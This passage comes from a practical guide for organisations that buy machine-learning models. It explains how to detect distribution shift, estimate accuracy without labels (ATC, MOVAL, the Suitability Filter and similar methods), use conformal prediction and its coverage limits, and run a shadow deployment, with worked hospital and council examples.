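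A detected difference may also be harmless. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and ran it on photographs from the opposite range. The test correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. They also found a harmless difference between the official training and test sets of a well-known collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right. Two real sites will nearly always differ in something, so a buyer with enough cases should expect this test to detect a difference.

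Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a difference between the vendor's cases and local ones matters. The buyer trains a simple classifier to tell the two apart, picks the local cases that the classifier identifies most confidently, and has an expert label only those. If the purchased model does badly on them, the difference is probably harmful. In their experiments, this took one label for every 100 to 1,000 cases in the sample. The method does not estimate accuracy on the buyer's ordinary cases, and it will miss errors on cases that look normal.

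Many vendors won't provide a sample, but the buyer can instead compare later batches with the cases from its own acceptance test. This can show when the buyer's cases have moved away from those on which the model passed, but not how they differ from the vendor's. Conformal outlier tests make a similar comparison for one case at a time.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. If it puts a patient's risk at 30% and answers "no", its confidence is 70%. If those probabilities were right, average confidence would equal accuracy, and the buyer could calculate accuracy without labels.

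Failure is hard to spot without labelled cases because models are often overconfident on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a council buys a model that sorts repair requests into urgent and routine. The vendor and the council each run it on 1,000 requests.

| Model's confidence | Vendor's requests | Correct | Council's requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 300 | 240 |
| 80% | 400 | 320 | 400 | 260 |
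| 50% | 200 | 100 | 300 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 650 |

On the vendor's requests, the model's average confidence is 80%, which matches its accuracy. On the council's requests, average confidence is about 76%, but accuracy is only 65%. The council can't see the accuracy figures, so a 15-point drop in accuracy would look like a drop of less than 5 points.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose a correction called average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. ATC uses labelled cases from the original site to find a confidence threshold such that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. In the example, any threshold between 50% and 80% works, because 800 requests lie above it and 800 answers are correct. At the council, 700 requests lie above the threshold, so the estimated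 accuracy is 70%.

That estimate is closer to the real accuracy but still 5 points too high, and it is closer only because the council's requests produced fewer high scores. If the council's scores were spread like the vendor's, and accuracy at each confidence level stayed as low as it is now, the real accuracy would be 68%, but both methods would still estimate 80%.

ATC did well on many real datasets. For models tested on newly collected photographs of familiar objects, average confidence was wrong by about 18 points, or 6 after the researchers recalibrated the models on the original data. ATC was wrong by less than 1 point after the same recalibration. On satellite images, its error was under 3 points. But when the test contained kinds of animals or objects missing from the training data, ATC's average error ranged from about 7 to 18 points. ATC could be similarly inaccurate at a hospital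 that treats a group of patients missing from the vendor's data.

### MOVAL

For a rare disease, the buyer needs to know the model's sensitivity, which is harder to estimate from its confidence than overall accuracy is. A model trained on many healthy patients and few ill ones tends to be too confident about the common answer and not confident enough about the rare one. Applying the same correction to both can produce the right estimate of overall accuracy while the confidence in each answer is still wrong.

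Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, present MOVAL, a tool that corrects a model's confidence separately for each possible answer. It adjusts the raw scores that a neural network produces before converting them into probabilities. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number. If the raw scores for two answers are 4 and 0, the model's confidence is 98%, but dividing both scores by 2 lowers it to 88%. MOVAL finds a separate divisor for each answer so that, in labelled data from the original site, the model's average confidence in the cases given that answer matches the share that were correct. It can also set a separate ATC threshold for each answer, and its final version averages several such estimates.

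The researchers tested MOVAL in 6,572 settings across six tasks. Compared with the best existing method, it reduced the error in estimated accuracy by 36.4%, from 4.9 points to 3.1. Other tasks involved outlining organs or damaged tissue on scans, which is usually measured by how well the model's outline overlaps with an expert's. MOVAL reduced the error in estimated overlap by 51.2% for 2D images and 52.0% for 3D ones.

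These are large improvements, but some of the remaining errors are too big for an acceptance decision. In the classification tasks, MOVAL's estimates of sensitivity were wrong by about 16 points on average, and its estimates of PPV by about 24. A hospital that needs 90% sensitivity can't check it with an estimate that inaccurate. The shifts in these tasks were also mostly artificial, since 190 of the 197 were altered versions of small photographs and only seven were real collections of skin images from other institutions. MOVAL did reasonably well on those seven, where its estimates of accuracy were off by 3.9 points on average.

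MOVAL requires raw scores and labelled cases from the site where the vendor developed the model, which a buyer may not have. In one task, about 60 labelled cases per category were enough for stable results. The vendor could fit MOVAL's corrections itself and give the buyer only those, since the original cases aren't needed afterwards. A buyer who gets raw scores could also fit the corrections on its own acceptance-test cases and use MOVAL to monitor the model later.

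Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner. They say it works best when labels mean the same thing at both sites and the patients are similar. A buyer often can't be sure of either. The researchers recommend checking a small labelled sample when the change may be more severe.

### A second opinion

Disagreement with a second model can warn a buyer of errors without relying on the first model's confidence. Suppose a hospital runs two products on the same 1,000 scans and they give different answers on 200. If each scan has one correct answer, at least one product is wrong on each of those 200. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 20%, so at least one product has an error rate of 10% or more. The disagreement doesn't show which product that is, but a radiologist can start by reviewing those 200 scans.

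Agreement between two products doesn't show that either is accurate. Products trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so a hospital could see them agree on 99% of scans while both miss the same type of tumour.

A general-purpose model might make different mistakes from a specialised one. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine the answers of the model under test with those of CLIP, a model trained on a huge variety of images and captions. They put the two models' confidence on the same scale, give more weight to the more confident one, and estimate accuracy from how closely the tested model matches the combined answer. Their estimates were off by 6.53 points on average, against 6.72 for the next best method. Replacing CLIP with a different model raised the error to 7.32, a bigger difference than the method's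 lead over its rival. The method needs labelled cases from the original site to set a threshold.

### Tests aimed only at harmful changes

Some newer methods are designed to ignore harmless differences between new and familiar cases. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes one called Detectron, which trains a second model to disagree with the purchased one on new cases. Detectron raises an alarm if the second model can disagree much more often on these than it could on familiar cases. The reasoning is that the training data constrain a model's answers tightly on familiar cases and less so on unfamiliar ones.

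*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that gets a similar signal by generating many variants of a model's final layer. It raises an alarm if the variant that differs most from the original model disagrees with it unusually often. D3M doesn't need the training data once monitoring starts, but it does need a model trained with this special final layer. Detectron needs the training data. The vendor would therefore usually have to run either method.

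The latest version, CALD (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026, *When to Trust a PFN*), is for models that make predictions from tables of data. It briefly retrains part of the model to reverse its answers on new cases while keeping the correct answers on a few labelled familiar ones. If the model can do both easily, the new cases are probably unlike the familiar ones. Across 14 datasets, CALD detected harmful changes at least as well as 15 other methods, and it had the best balance between missed harm and false alarms on harmless changes. The mathematical proof that the signal works covers only severe changes, and its main condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it.

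*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) fits a purchase better because it divides the work between vendor and buyer. The vendor trains a small model that uses signals such as the purchased model's confidence to predict whether each answer is correct. The buyer supplies unlabelled cases. The filter then compares average predicted correctness on those cases and on the vendor's test set, and tests whether any drop is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand.

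The test starts from the assumption that the model is too inaccurate, so it can return only "suitable" or "inconclusive". With too few cases, the result will usually be "inconclusive", whereas an ordinary test for differences would find nothing wrong.

The researchers ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with a margin of zero. In the 8,400 where accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points, the filter never returned "suitable". It made some mistakes with smaller drops. All the experiments used three versions of one model and a single image collection, which the researchers divided into 46 batches, so they are much weaker evidence than 29,000 separate purchases would be.

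The filter also relies on the small model being as accurate about the buyer's cases as about the vendor's. Pouget and colleagues say there is no guarantee without knowing how far this is true, and they suggest measuring it with a small labelled sample from the buyer:

adjusted margin = original margin + overestimate on the vendor's cases − overestimate on the buyer's cases

A buyer might accept a 5-point drop in accuracy. If the small model overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the vendor's cases and 4 points on the buyer's, the 3-point difference reduces the margin to 2 points. Prediction-powered inference likewise uses labelled cases to correct a model's estimates. Without labels for some of the buyer's cases, the buyer can't make this correction, and the filter can return "suitable" for a model that has failed.

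### Which changes defeat these methods?

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how closely each method's ranking of the models matched their ranking by real accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means the better models tended to get the worse scores. They called a method effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

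| Test cases | ATC | Agreement between models | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial faults | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife photographs from new camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays from the hardest patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

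Most methods worked on artificial noise and blur, the changes researchers had most often used to test them, but did much worse on the two medical datasets. A hospital that used agreement to choose between these chest X-ray models would probably have done worse than by choosing at random. One method reached 0.78 on the X-rays, but a hospital without labels could not have known which method to trust.

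The worst results came from groups for which a clue learned in training no longer worked. Most of the blond people in one training set of celebrity photographs were women, so models learned to connect hair colour with sex and confidently classified blond men as not blond. Checking the models' confidence couldn't reveal these mistakes, because the false clue made the models confident.

A good ranking doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. If a method overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points, it would still rank them perfectly. ODP-Bench is therefore more relevant to a buyer choosing between products than to one checking whether a product meets its pass mark.

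### Why no method can be certain

Garg and colleagues proved that better software cannot remove this problem. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the vendor's labelled data and the buyer's inputs could not determine the model's accuracy at the new site without some assumption about how the relationship between inputs and correct answers may have changed.

For example, a model might flag every patient with a cough as having influenza. At the vendor's site, 20% of patients have influenza, 80% of those patients cough, and 10% of the others do, so the model flags 24% of patients. At the buyer's hospital it flags 38%. The higher rate may be due to an influenza outbreak, or to smoke from a nearby fire making healthy people cough.

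| Per 1,000 patients | Outbreak | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who cough, all flagged | 380 | 380 |
| Patients with influenza | 400 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 320 | 160 |
| PPV | 84% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 74% |

The model receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs in both situations. Any PPV estimate based only on those inputs and outputs must therefore be the same for both, so it will be wrong by at least 21 points in one of them.

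An assumption can settle the matter. If the hospital knows that only the number of influenza cases has changed, it can calculate the new share:

share of true cases = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.38 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 40%, which is correct for the outbreak but twice the real figure for the smoke. To tell the two apart, the buyer needs other information, such as a few influenza test results or a report from a nurse who has noticed the smoke.

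In that example, the share flagged at least changed. Suppose instead a council decides that broken boilers no longer count as urgent. Tenants send the same letters, and the model gives the same answers with the same confidence. If boilers account for 100 of every 1,000 requests and the model marks them all as urgent, its accuracy falls by 10 percentage points. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this kind of change in two domains, and none of its label-free measures changed.

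### What to do about an alarm, or no alarm

Alarms about broken inputs deserve the most trust, and the buyer should stop relying on the affected outputs until someone fixes the fault. A sudden jump in the share of cases flagged also needs prompt attention, particularly if it coincides with new equipment or software. The buyer can label some cases from before and after the jump to find out whether performance changed. When two products disagree often, it makes sense to label the disputed cases first.

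A statistical difference in the inputs, or a fall in estimated accuracy, is weaker evidence of failure. It justifies labelling a sample, but a buyer who rejects a model on that basis alone could turn down a good product just because their patients are older than the vendor's.

If there is no alarm, performance may be unchanged, the batch may be too small, or the inputs and outputs may not reveal the change. The buyer therefore needs to keep labelling some randomly chosen cases even when there are no alarms, including cases the model did not flag. A buyer who labelled only the batches that set off alarms would not discover failures like the boiler example until tenants complained.

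## What can conformal prediction guarantee a buyer?

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a list of possible answers, called a prediction set. The buyer chooses a target for coverage, the share of lists that contain the correct answer, such as 90%. The method achieves that target on average if new cases resemble the labelled ones. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model produces long lists, and a list of every possible answer gives the buyer no information.

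### From scores to lists

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs only the model's scores, so a buyer can use it without access to the model's internals. For example, a housing office might have a model that gives each repair request a probability of being urgent, soon or routine. Officers label 99 past requests, which form the calibration set. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with score calibration.) The office then takes three steps:

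1. For each labelled request, subtract the probability the model gave to the correct answer from 1. If a request was urgent and the model gave "urgent" 70%, its score is 0.30. A high score means that the model fits the correct answer badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Here it might be 0.85.
3. For a new request, list every answer that would score 0.85 or less, meaning every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

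If the model gives a new request 60% for urgent, 30% for soon and 10% for routine, the list contains "urgent" and "soon". If it gives 90%, 7% and 3%, the list contains only "urgent".

With *n* labelled cases, the cut-off is the *k*-th smallest score, where:

*k* = (*n* + 1) × target coverage, rounded up

A 90% target needs at least nine labelled cases, and a 95% target needs at least 19. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n*, and the office has to list every possible answer for every case.

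If the software outputs only a label, the method amounts to an ordinary accuracy test. Each score is then 0 for a right answer or 1 for a wrong one. If the model gets at least 90 of the 99 requests right, the cut-off is 0 and each list contains just the model's answer. Otherwise the cut-off is 1 and each list contains every possible label.

### Why the guarantee holds

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, state the guarantee as follows, with the upper limit applying when no two scores are equal:

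target ≤ probability that the list contains the correct answer ≤ target + 1 ÷ (*n* + 1)

The proof depends on where the new request's score ranks when sorted with the scores of the 99 labelled requests. If the order of the cases carries no information, the new request is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Its correct answer is on the list exactly when its score is among the 90 lowest, which has a probability of 90 in 100. This reasoning applies regardless of how the model works or how accurate it is.

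The condition about order is called exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that it is weaker than the usual assumption of independent cases from one source. If the office draws 100 requests at random from an archive of 500, the draws are exchangeable but not independent, because no request can come up twice. A new scanner, a change in the repairs policy or a cold winter can break exchangeability, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

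### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the office might have drawn. In practice the office draws one set and uses the same cut-off for months. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the exact distribution of the resulting coverage. For 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, it is Beta(90, 10), with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%.

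| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 points | 20% |
| 50 | 4 points | 11% |
| 99 | 3 points | 6% |
| 200 | 2 points | under 2% |
| 1,000 | 1 point | almost zero |

The spreadsheet formula BETA.DIST(0.85, 90, 10, TRUE) gives the 6% in the table. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, found the same pattern with images of colon tissue. When they calibrated on 10 images, coverage was below 85% in 19% of attempts, and the problem disappeared at 200 images. They worry that clinicians will hear that the guarantee holds for any number of cases and use too few.

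A buyer can protect itself with a stricter cut-off. If the housing office takes the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, the chance that coverage is below 90% falls to about 2.5%, but its lists will be longer.

### Did the vendor or the buyer set the cut-off?

Buyers can use prediction sets in two ways, and they need to read the results differently.

If the vendor set the cut-off on its own cases, the buyer can label some local cases and count how many lists contain the correct answer. Suppose the vendor used 1,000 cases and a 90% target, and the buyer labels 100. If the two sites' cases are exchangeable, about 90 lists will contain the correct answer, with a standard deviation of about 3. A count of 80 would be strong evidence of a shift that affects the model's errors. If the vendor had used only 99 cases, the standard deviation would be about 4 and the evidence weaker. Because this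 check uses reference labels, it can detect changes that label-free methods miss, such as a council's decision that broken boilers are no longer urgent.

If the buyer sets the cut-off on its own cases, the method brings coverage back to about 90% whether the model is good or bad. Good coverage is therefore not evidence of a good model, and the buyer has to look at the length of the lists. Li and colleagues, who built the label-free tool MOVAL, also note that conformal guarantees do not directly reflect a model's performance.

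In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, Chutani and Yalavarthy (2026) tried both on retinal scans. They trained a model on one collection, set a 95% target, and tested it on a second collection, taken with scanners from several makers, and on scans from an eye hospital in Tehran. For the local cut-offs, they used labelled scans from 10% of the outside patients.

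| | Mixed collection | Tehran hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with the original cut-offs | 92% | 79% |
| Lists with one answer | 97% | 90% |
| Coverage with local cut-offs | 95% | 95% |
| Lists with one answer | 92% | 30% |

With the original cut-offs, the model gave a single answer for nine in ten Tehran scans, but about one list in five did not contain the correct diagnosis. Local cut-offs corrected the coverage, but then only three in ten lists gave a single answer. The paper calls the locally calibrated lists compact, but a clinic hoping to save specialists' time would probably disagree. The original cut-offs failed in Tehran even though the hospital used the same make of scanner as the original collection.

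The change can be much smaller. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that a blood-cell model recalibrated on 1,000 outside images got 90.2% coverage on another 1,000, against a target of 90%. At a 95% target, only 6.4% of the lists had more than one answer, up from none on the original data. A buyer who saw this result could reasonably go ahead if the model also passed its acceptance test.

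A short list of possible answers doesn't show that a model is safe if the cut-off for the list was set on data from elsewhere. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five kidney-disease models on patients from a hospital in India and tested them on 97 patients in Boston. The models' lists included the right answer for only 21% to 25% of the Boston patients, against a target of 90%. One model listed just one answer for each patient and was right for 23 of them. That is also the number who had the disease, so the model may have called everyone ill. The test was extreme, because seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston and Eniolade filled them in with standard values from the Indian data. A buyer with a badly connected data feed could create much the same situation.

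As with a threshold, the buyer should check coverage on cases it did not use to set the cut-off.

### Prostate biopsies from other laboratories

The most detailed medical example is *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a model to find prostate cancer in biopsies from a Swedish screening trial and set separate cut-offs for cancer and benign tissue, with a target of 99.9%. If the model listed both cancer and benign as possible answers, the biopsy went to a pathologist.

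On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, one list was wrong and 175 (22%) contained both answers. The model alone made 14 errors. This comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because a pathologist still has to read the 175 uncertain biopsies and may misread some. The 99.9% target was also higher than the data could support. By the rank argument, it requires at least 999 calibration cases of each kind, and the researchers had 366 with cancer. That is enough for a guarantee of about 99.7%, or one miss in 367 cancers, and they observed one miss in 354.

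To isolate the effect of the scanner, they then used 449 slides scanned on two machines. A model trained only on images from one machine made more errors on images from the other than the method should have allowed. Errors also exceeded the limit on 330 slides from a Stockholm hospital and 1,220 from Stavanger in Norway, where both the laboratory and the scanner were different.

The researchers estimated that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need 49 slides to detect the difference for the new scanner, 10 for the Stockholm hospital and 12 for Stavanger. A buyer could label that few slides in a day or two. But these estimates apply to large differences, and a hospital that wanted to know the model's sensitivity would still need a full acceptance test.

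The lists also helped with rare tissue that pathologists find hard to classify. The model alone misclassified 44 of 179 such biopsies, while only three of the lists were wrong. But 143 lists contained both answers, so a pathologist would have to read 80% of these biopsies, which seems appropriate for cases the model had hardly seen in training. Olsson and colleagues did not test the method in live use.

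### Average coverage can hide the worst errors

Coverage of 90% is an average over all cases. Coverage can be far lower for the patients who matter most, especially if they are rare.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses records from 82 US hospitals to predict deaths in intensive care. For one model, coverage, the share of patients whose list of possible outcomes included the true one, was 89.5% overall but only 16.1% among patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so lists that left out "death" for nearly everyone would still be right about 90% of the time. Coverage among patients who died also depended on the scale of the model's probabilities. It rose to 59.3% when the researchers multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated, and fell to 2.4% when they divided the odds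 by four. The AUROC stayed the same, and overall coverage hardly changed.

Calibrating separately by outcome and level of risk raised coverage among deaths to 90.8%, but then 63.7% of patients got both "survives" and "dies" on their list. That result probably gives a more accurate picture of how well the model can distinguish the two outcomes. A buyer who had seen only the 89.5% figure would have had no warning of this limitation.

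In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) found the same problem in a model that sorts images into seven skin conditions. Coverage met the target overall, but it was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for melanoma.

Conformal prediction can become less reliable at a new site. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) calibrated models on retinal photographs from one Indian hospital and tested them on photographs from another Indian clinic. With the simplest score and a 90% target, only 30% to 45% of the lists of possible grades for severe disease contained the correct grade. With a different score and a 95% target, one model's lists contained the correct grade 90.7% of the time overall, which a buyer might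 accept, but only 75% of the time for severe disease. Requiring each list to be an unbroken run of grades, such as moderate to severe, raised that 75% to 94.5%, but the lists then averaged three of the five possible grades, so they were not very informative. The percentages for severe disease are rough because there were only 84 severe cases.

The usual remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each possible answer, as Olsson and colleagues did. The office in the earlier example would use only the scores of its urgent requests to decide whether "urgent" belongs on a list. Each answer then has its own guarantee, which holds even if some answers become more or less common, as long as cases with the same correct answer still look as they did when the cut-offs were set.

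Calibrating each answer separately takes more labels, because each answer needs its own calibration cases. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (Shukla, Tib and Garg, 2026) used four groups of sepsis patients, and the smallest had only nine deaths. Nine is the minimum for a 90% target, and a hospital that calibrated on those nine would have about a 13% chance of coverage below 80% among patients who die. A buyer can also set cut-offs by sex, age or ethnicity, but Mehrtens and colleagues warn that setting them for each combination of group and answer quickly uses up the available cases.

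Coverage can vary between hospitals too. In one study, You and colleagues grouped patients by whether the hospital had recorded a particular measurement, and gave each group its own cut-off. With all hospitals pooled, this brought the groups' coverage closer to the target. Within individual hospitals, the improvement was smaller for two of the three models, and coverage for the third was slightly further from the target, possibly by chance. This is partly because pooling lets errors cancel out. If coverage is 84% at one hospital and 96% at another of the same size, the average meets a 90% target exactly. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for coverage at each site.

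No conformal method can offer a useful guarantee for every individual without further assumptions. A new patient may not closely resemble any past patient, so the only list certain to include the correct answer for that patient is one that includes every possible answer.

### Questions with two answers

Many purchased models answer a yes-or-no question, and lists are least useful there. A list can contain yes, no, both or neither. Mehrtens and colleagues give two ways for a model to reach 90% coverage:

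| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, correct | 80% | 0% |
| One answer, wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Both answers | 10% | 90% |

Both models meet the target, but every single-answer list from the second one is wrong. Staff might act on single-answer lists and review the rest, but they cannot tell from the coverage guarantee how often those single answers will be right. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a different method for this purpose, in which the buyer accepts only answers above a chosen confidence level and uses labelled cases to put a limit on the error rate among the accepted answers.

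Longer lists can also mislead. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for cervical cell images with the range of answers several experts had given. The sets usually contained the correct class but often included others that the experts considered unlikely. A doctor who takes every item on such a list seriously could order unnecessary tests.

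### Unusual cases and changes over time

The rank argument can also identify unusual cases. The buyer needs some measure of how unusual a case is, such as how low the model's confidence is, and compares each new case with *n* past ones:

p-value = (1 + number of past cases at least as unusual) ÷ (*n* + 1)

With 99 past cases and a limit of 5%, the buyer flags a new case if no more than four past cases were at least as unusual. If nothing has changed, this rule will still flag up to about 5% of cases, or 50 in every 1,000.

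To test whether cases are changing over time, a buyer can make a series of imaginary bets, starting with £1. The buyer ranks each new case by how unusual it is compared with all those before it, breaking ties at random, to get a p-value. The money is multiplied by 1.5 when the p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.5 when it is above. If the order of the cases carries no information, the two outcomes are equally likely. In that case the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1%. If a new scanner makes cases more unusual and 80% of the p-values fall below 0.5, the money will typically reach £100 after about 25 cases.

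Unlike an ordinary test, the bet lets the buyer check the result after every case without raising the false-alarm rate. Like other checks, it cannot detect a change in what counts as correct if its measure uses only inputs and outputs. It can if the measure uses the score of the correct answer, but then every case needs a label.

Buyers can also adjust the lists as they learn the correct answers. After a list that misses the correct answer, the buyer makes the next lists longer, and after one that includes it, slightly shorter. With a 90% target, each lengthening is nine times as large as each shortening, so the two balance when one list in ten is wrong. This keeps long-run coverage near the target even when cases change, but only if the correct answers arrive quickly. Longer lists can also make it harder to notice that the model is failing. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under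 Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of models for COVID-19 data, found coverage of 84% to nearly 100% before deployment and 12% to 100% afterwards. Continuous adjustment restored average coverage but made the lists much less informative.

### Limits on other kinds of error

A buyer may care about an error other than a missing answer on a list. For example, a council might buy software that blacks out personal details in documents before publication, and want it to leave no more than 5% of those details visible on average. The software gives each word a score and blacks out words that score above a threshold, which the council can lower to black out more words.

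Conformal risk control sets that threshold from labelled documents. For each of *n* documents, the council works out the share of personal details left visible, from 0 to 1. It then uses the highest threshold that satisfies this condition:

(total of the shares + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ 5%

With 99 documents, the shares can add up to at most 4. The method requires that lowering the threshold never leaves more details visible, and that future documents are exchangeable with the labelled ones. The 5% is an average, so one document could still go out with every name in it. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many harmless words the software blacks out, so the council has to check that separately. Kladny and colleagues mention related methods, including "learn then test", which are meant to give a limit that holds with high probability for the one calibration set the buyer has. These usually need more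 labelled cases.

### When the buyer knows what has changed

If the vendor shares its calibration scores, the buyer may be able to reuse them. Suppose 20% of the vendor's patients and 60% of the hospital's are over 75. Each older patient in the vendor's calibration set gets a weight of 3 (60 ÷ 20), and each younger one a weight of 0.5 (40 ÷ 80). The hospital then sets the cut-off where the weighted share of scores reaches 90%, after adding the new patient's weight to the total.

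This works only if age is the only relevant difference and patients of the same age have the same chance of each outcome at both sites. A buyer will rarely be sure of that. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested four conformal methods, including one with weights, on pancreatic cancer data from a different group of patients. The target coverage was 95%, but none did better than about 85%. Coverage was 84.7% both with weights and for the same method without them. If the buyer can label 100 local cases, setting a local cut-off is simpler and depends on fewer assumptions.

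### What skill does it take?

The basic calculation is easy to do in a spreadsheet. With 99 scores in column A, SMALL(A1:A99, 90) gives the cut-off. The buyer needs the model's score for every possible answer, but some products display only the top score, so the buyer should ask for the full set before signing the contract.

The harder parts require knowledge of the work. Someone has to sample and label cases, as for an acceptance test, and decide which groups need their own cut-offs and what staff should do when a list contains several answers or none. Staff also have to tell whoever sets the cut-offs about changes in equipment, policy or software. Using weights, risk control or continuous adjustment requires a statistician, or at least someone who can test the code on made-up data with known answers.

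A buyer can use the same 99 randomly chosen labelled cases to set the cut-off and to measure the model's accuracy in the acceptance test, because setting the cut-off doesn't change the model's top answer. A buyer with only those labels should judge the model on accuracy first, because local calibration would give even a useless model 90% coverage.

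## What does running the model in shadow reveal?

In a shadow deployment, the buyer connects the model to its live data and records every output without showing it to the people making the decisions. In medicine this is called a silent trial. A broken data connection or an unmanageable number of alerts usually shows up within days, but a modest loss of accuracy can take months to confirm. Even a long shadow run can't show whether staff would do better with the model than without it.

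### Setting up the run

The buyer keeps the same version of the model throughout and connects it to the data feed it would use after going live. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for models that read microscope slides. Three institutions used it to run a model that predicts from a slide whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. At set intervals, the software searches the laboratory's records for eligible cases, sends new slides to the model and stores the results. The searches overlap so late entries aren't lost, and a code for each slide and model version prevents the same slide from running twice.

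The log has to record both results and failures, such as missing slides or model crashes, so that the laboratory can work out what share of eligible cases got an answer, and how quickly. A buyer without special software can log the case number, model version, time, score and any error in a spreadsheet.

Someone also has to decide beforehand what to do if a log reviewer sees an alert for a patient in danger whom the staff seem to have missed. The safest rule is to tell the staff and mark the case in the log, even though this may change the outcome the trial is measuring.

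Later, the buyer matches each output with what happened. Databases don't always record this in a usable form. In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) built a model at the University Hospital of Zurich to predict which patients would miss an MRI appointment. The booking system stored a list of status changes for each appointment, and the team's first program for turning these into "attended" or "missed" reached only 59.0% agreement with records collected by hand. Correcting the program raised agreement to 99.7%. The team needed only 329 hand-collected records to find and fix the problem, so a buyer could do a similar check.

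The buyer should also write down the stopping rules before the run starts. The run should stop at once if the data feed is faulty or if the share of flagged cases is far from what the vendor's figures imply. Otherwise, it should continue until it reaches the planned number of true cases. Good early results justify stopping early only if the buyer is using a sequential plan.

The buyer then decides whether to go live, using the pass marks from the acceptance test plus limits on alerts per day, failed cases and delays. If the model falls short, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) suggests recalibrating it, changing its threshold or the patients it covers, testing it further, or postponing its use. The buyer can also refuse the product.

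### What live cases add

A test on past cases can accidentally use information that nobody had at the time. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin et al., 2023) warns that researchers often exclude past patients for reasons that became known only after the model would have made its prediction. For example, a hospital might leave out everyone who was transferred elsewhere within a day. A live model has to score those patients too, because nobody knows yet that they will be transferred.

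Live data can also arrive late, out of order or not at all. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned six-month silent trial in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit in Toronto. When the team tested the data connection, half of the readings arrived in less than 5 seconds, but one in ten took more than 64. That delay hardly matters for a warning about the next few hours, but it could make a cardiac arrest alarm useless.

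An alert can also be correct but too late to help. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends comparing the time of the model's first alert with the time clinicians recognised the problem themselves. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 patients who deteriorate, but staff had already recognised the deterioration in 50 of those 80. Its sensitivity is 80%, but at most 30 patients could have benefited from an earlier warning.

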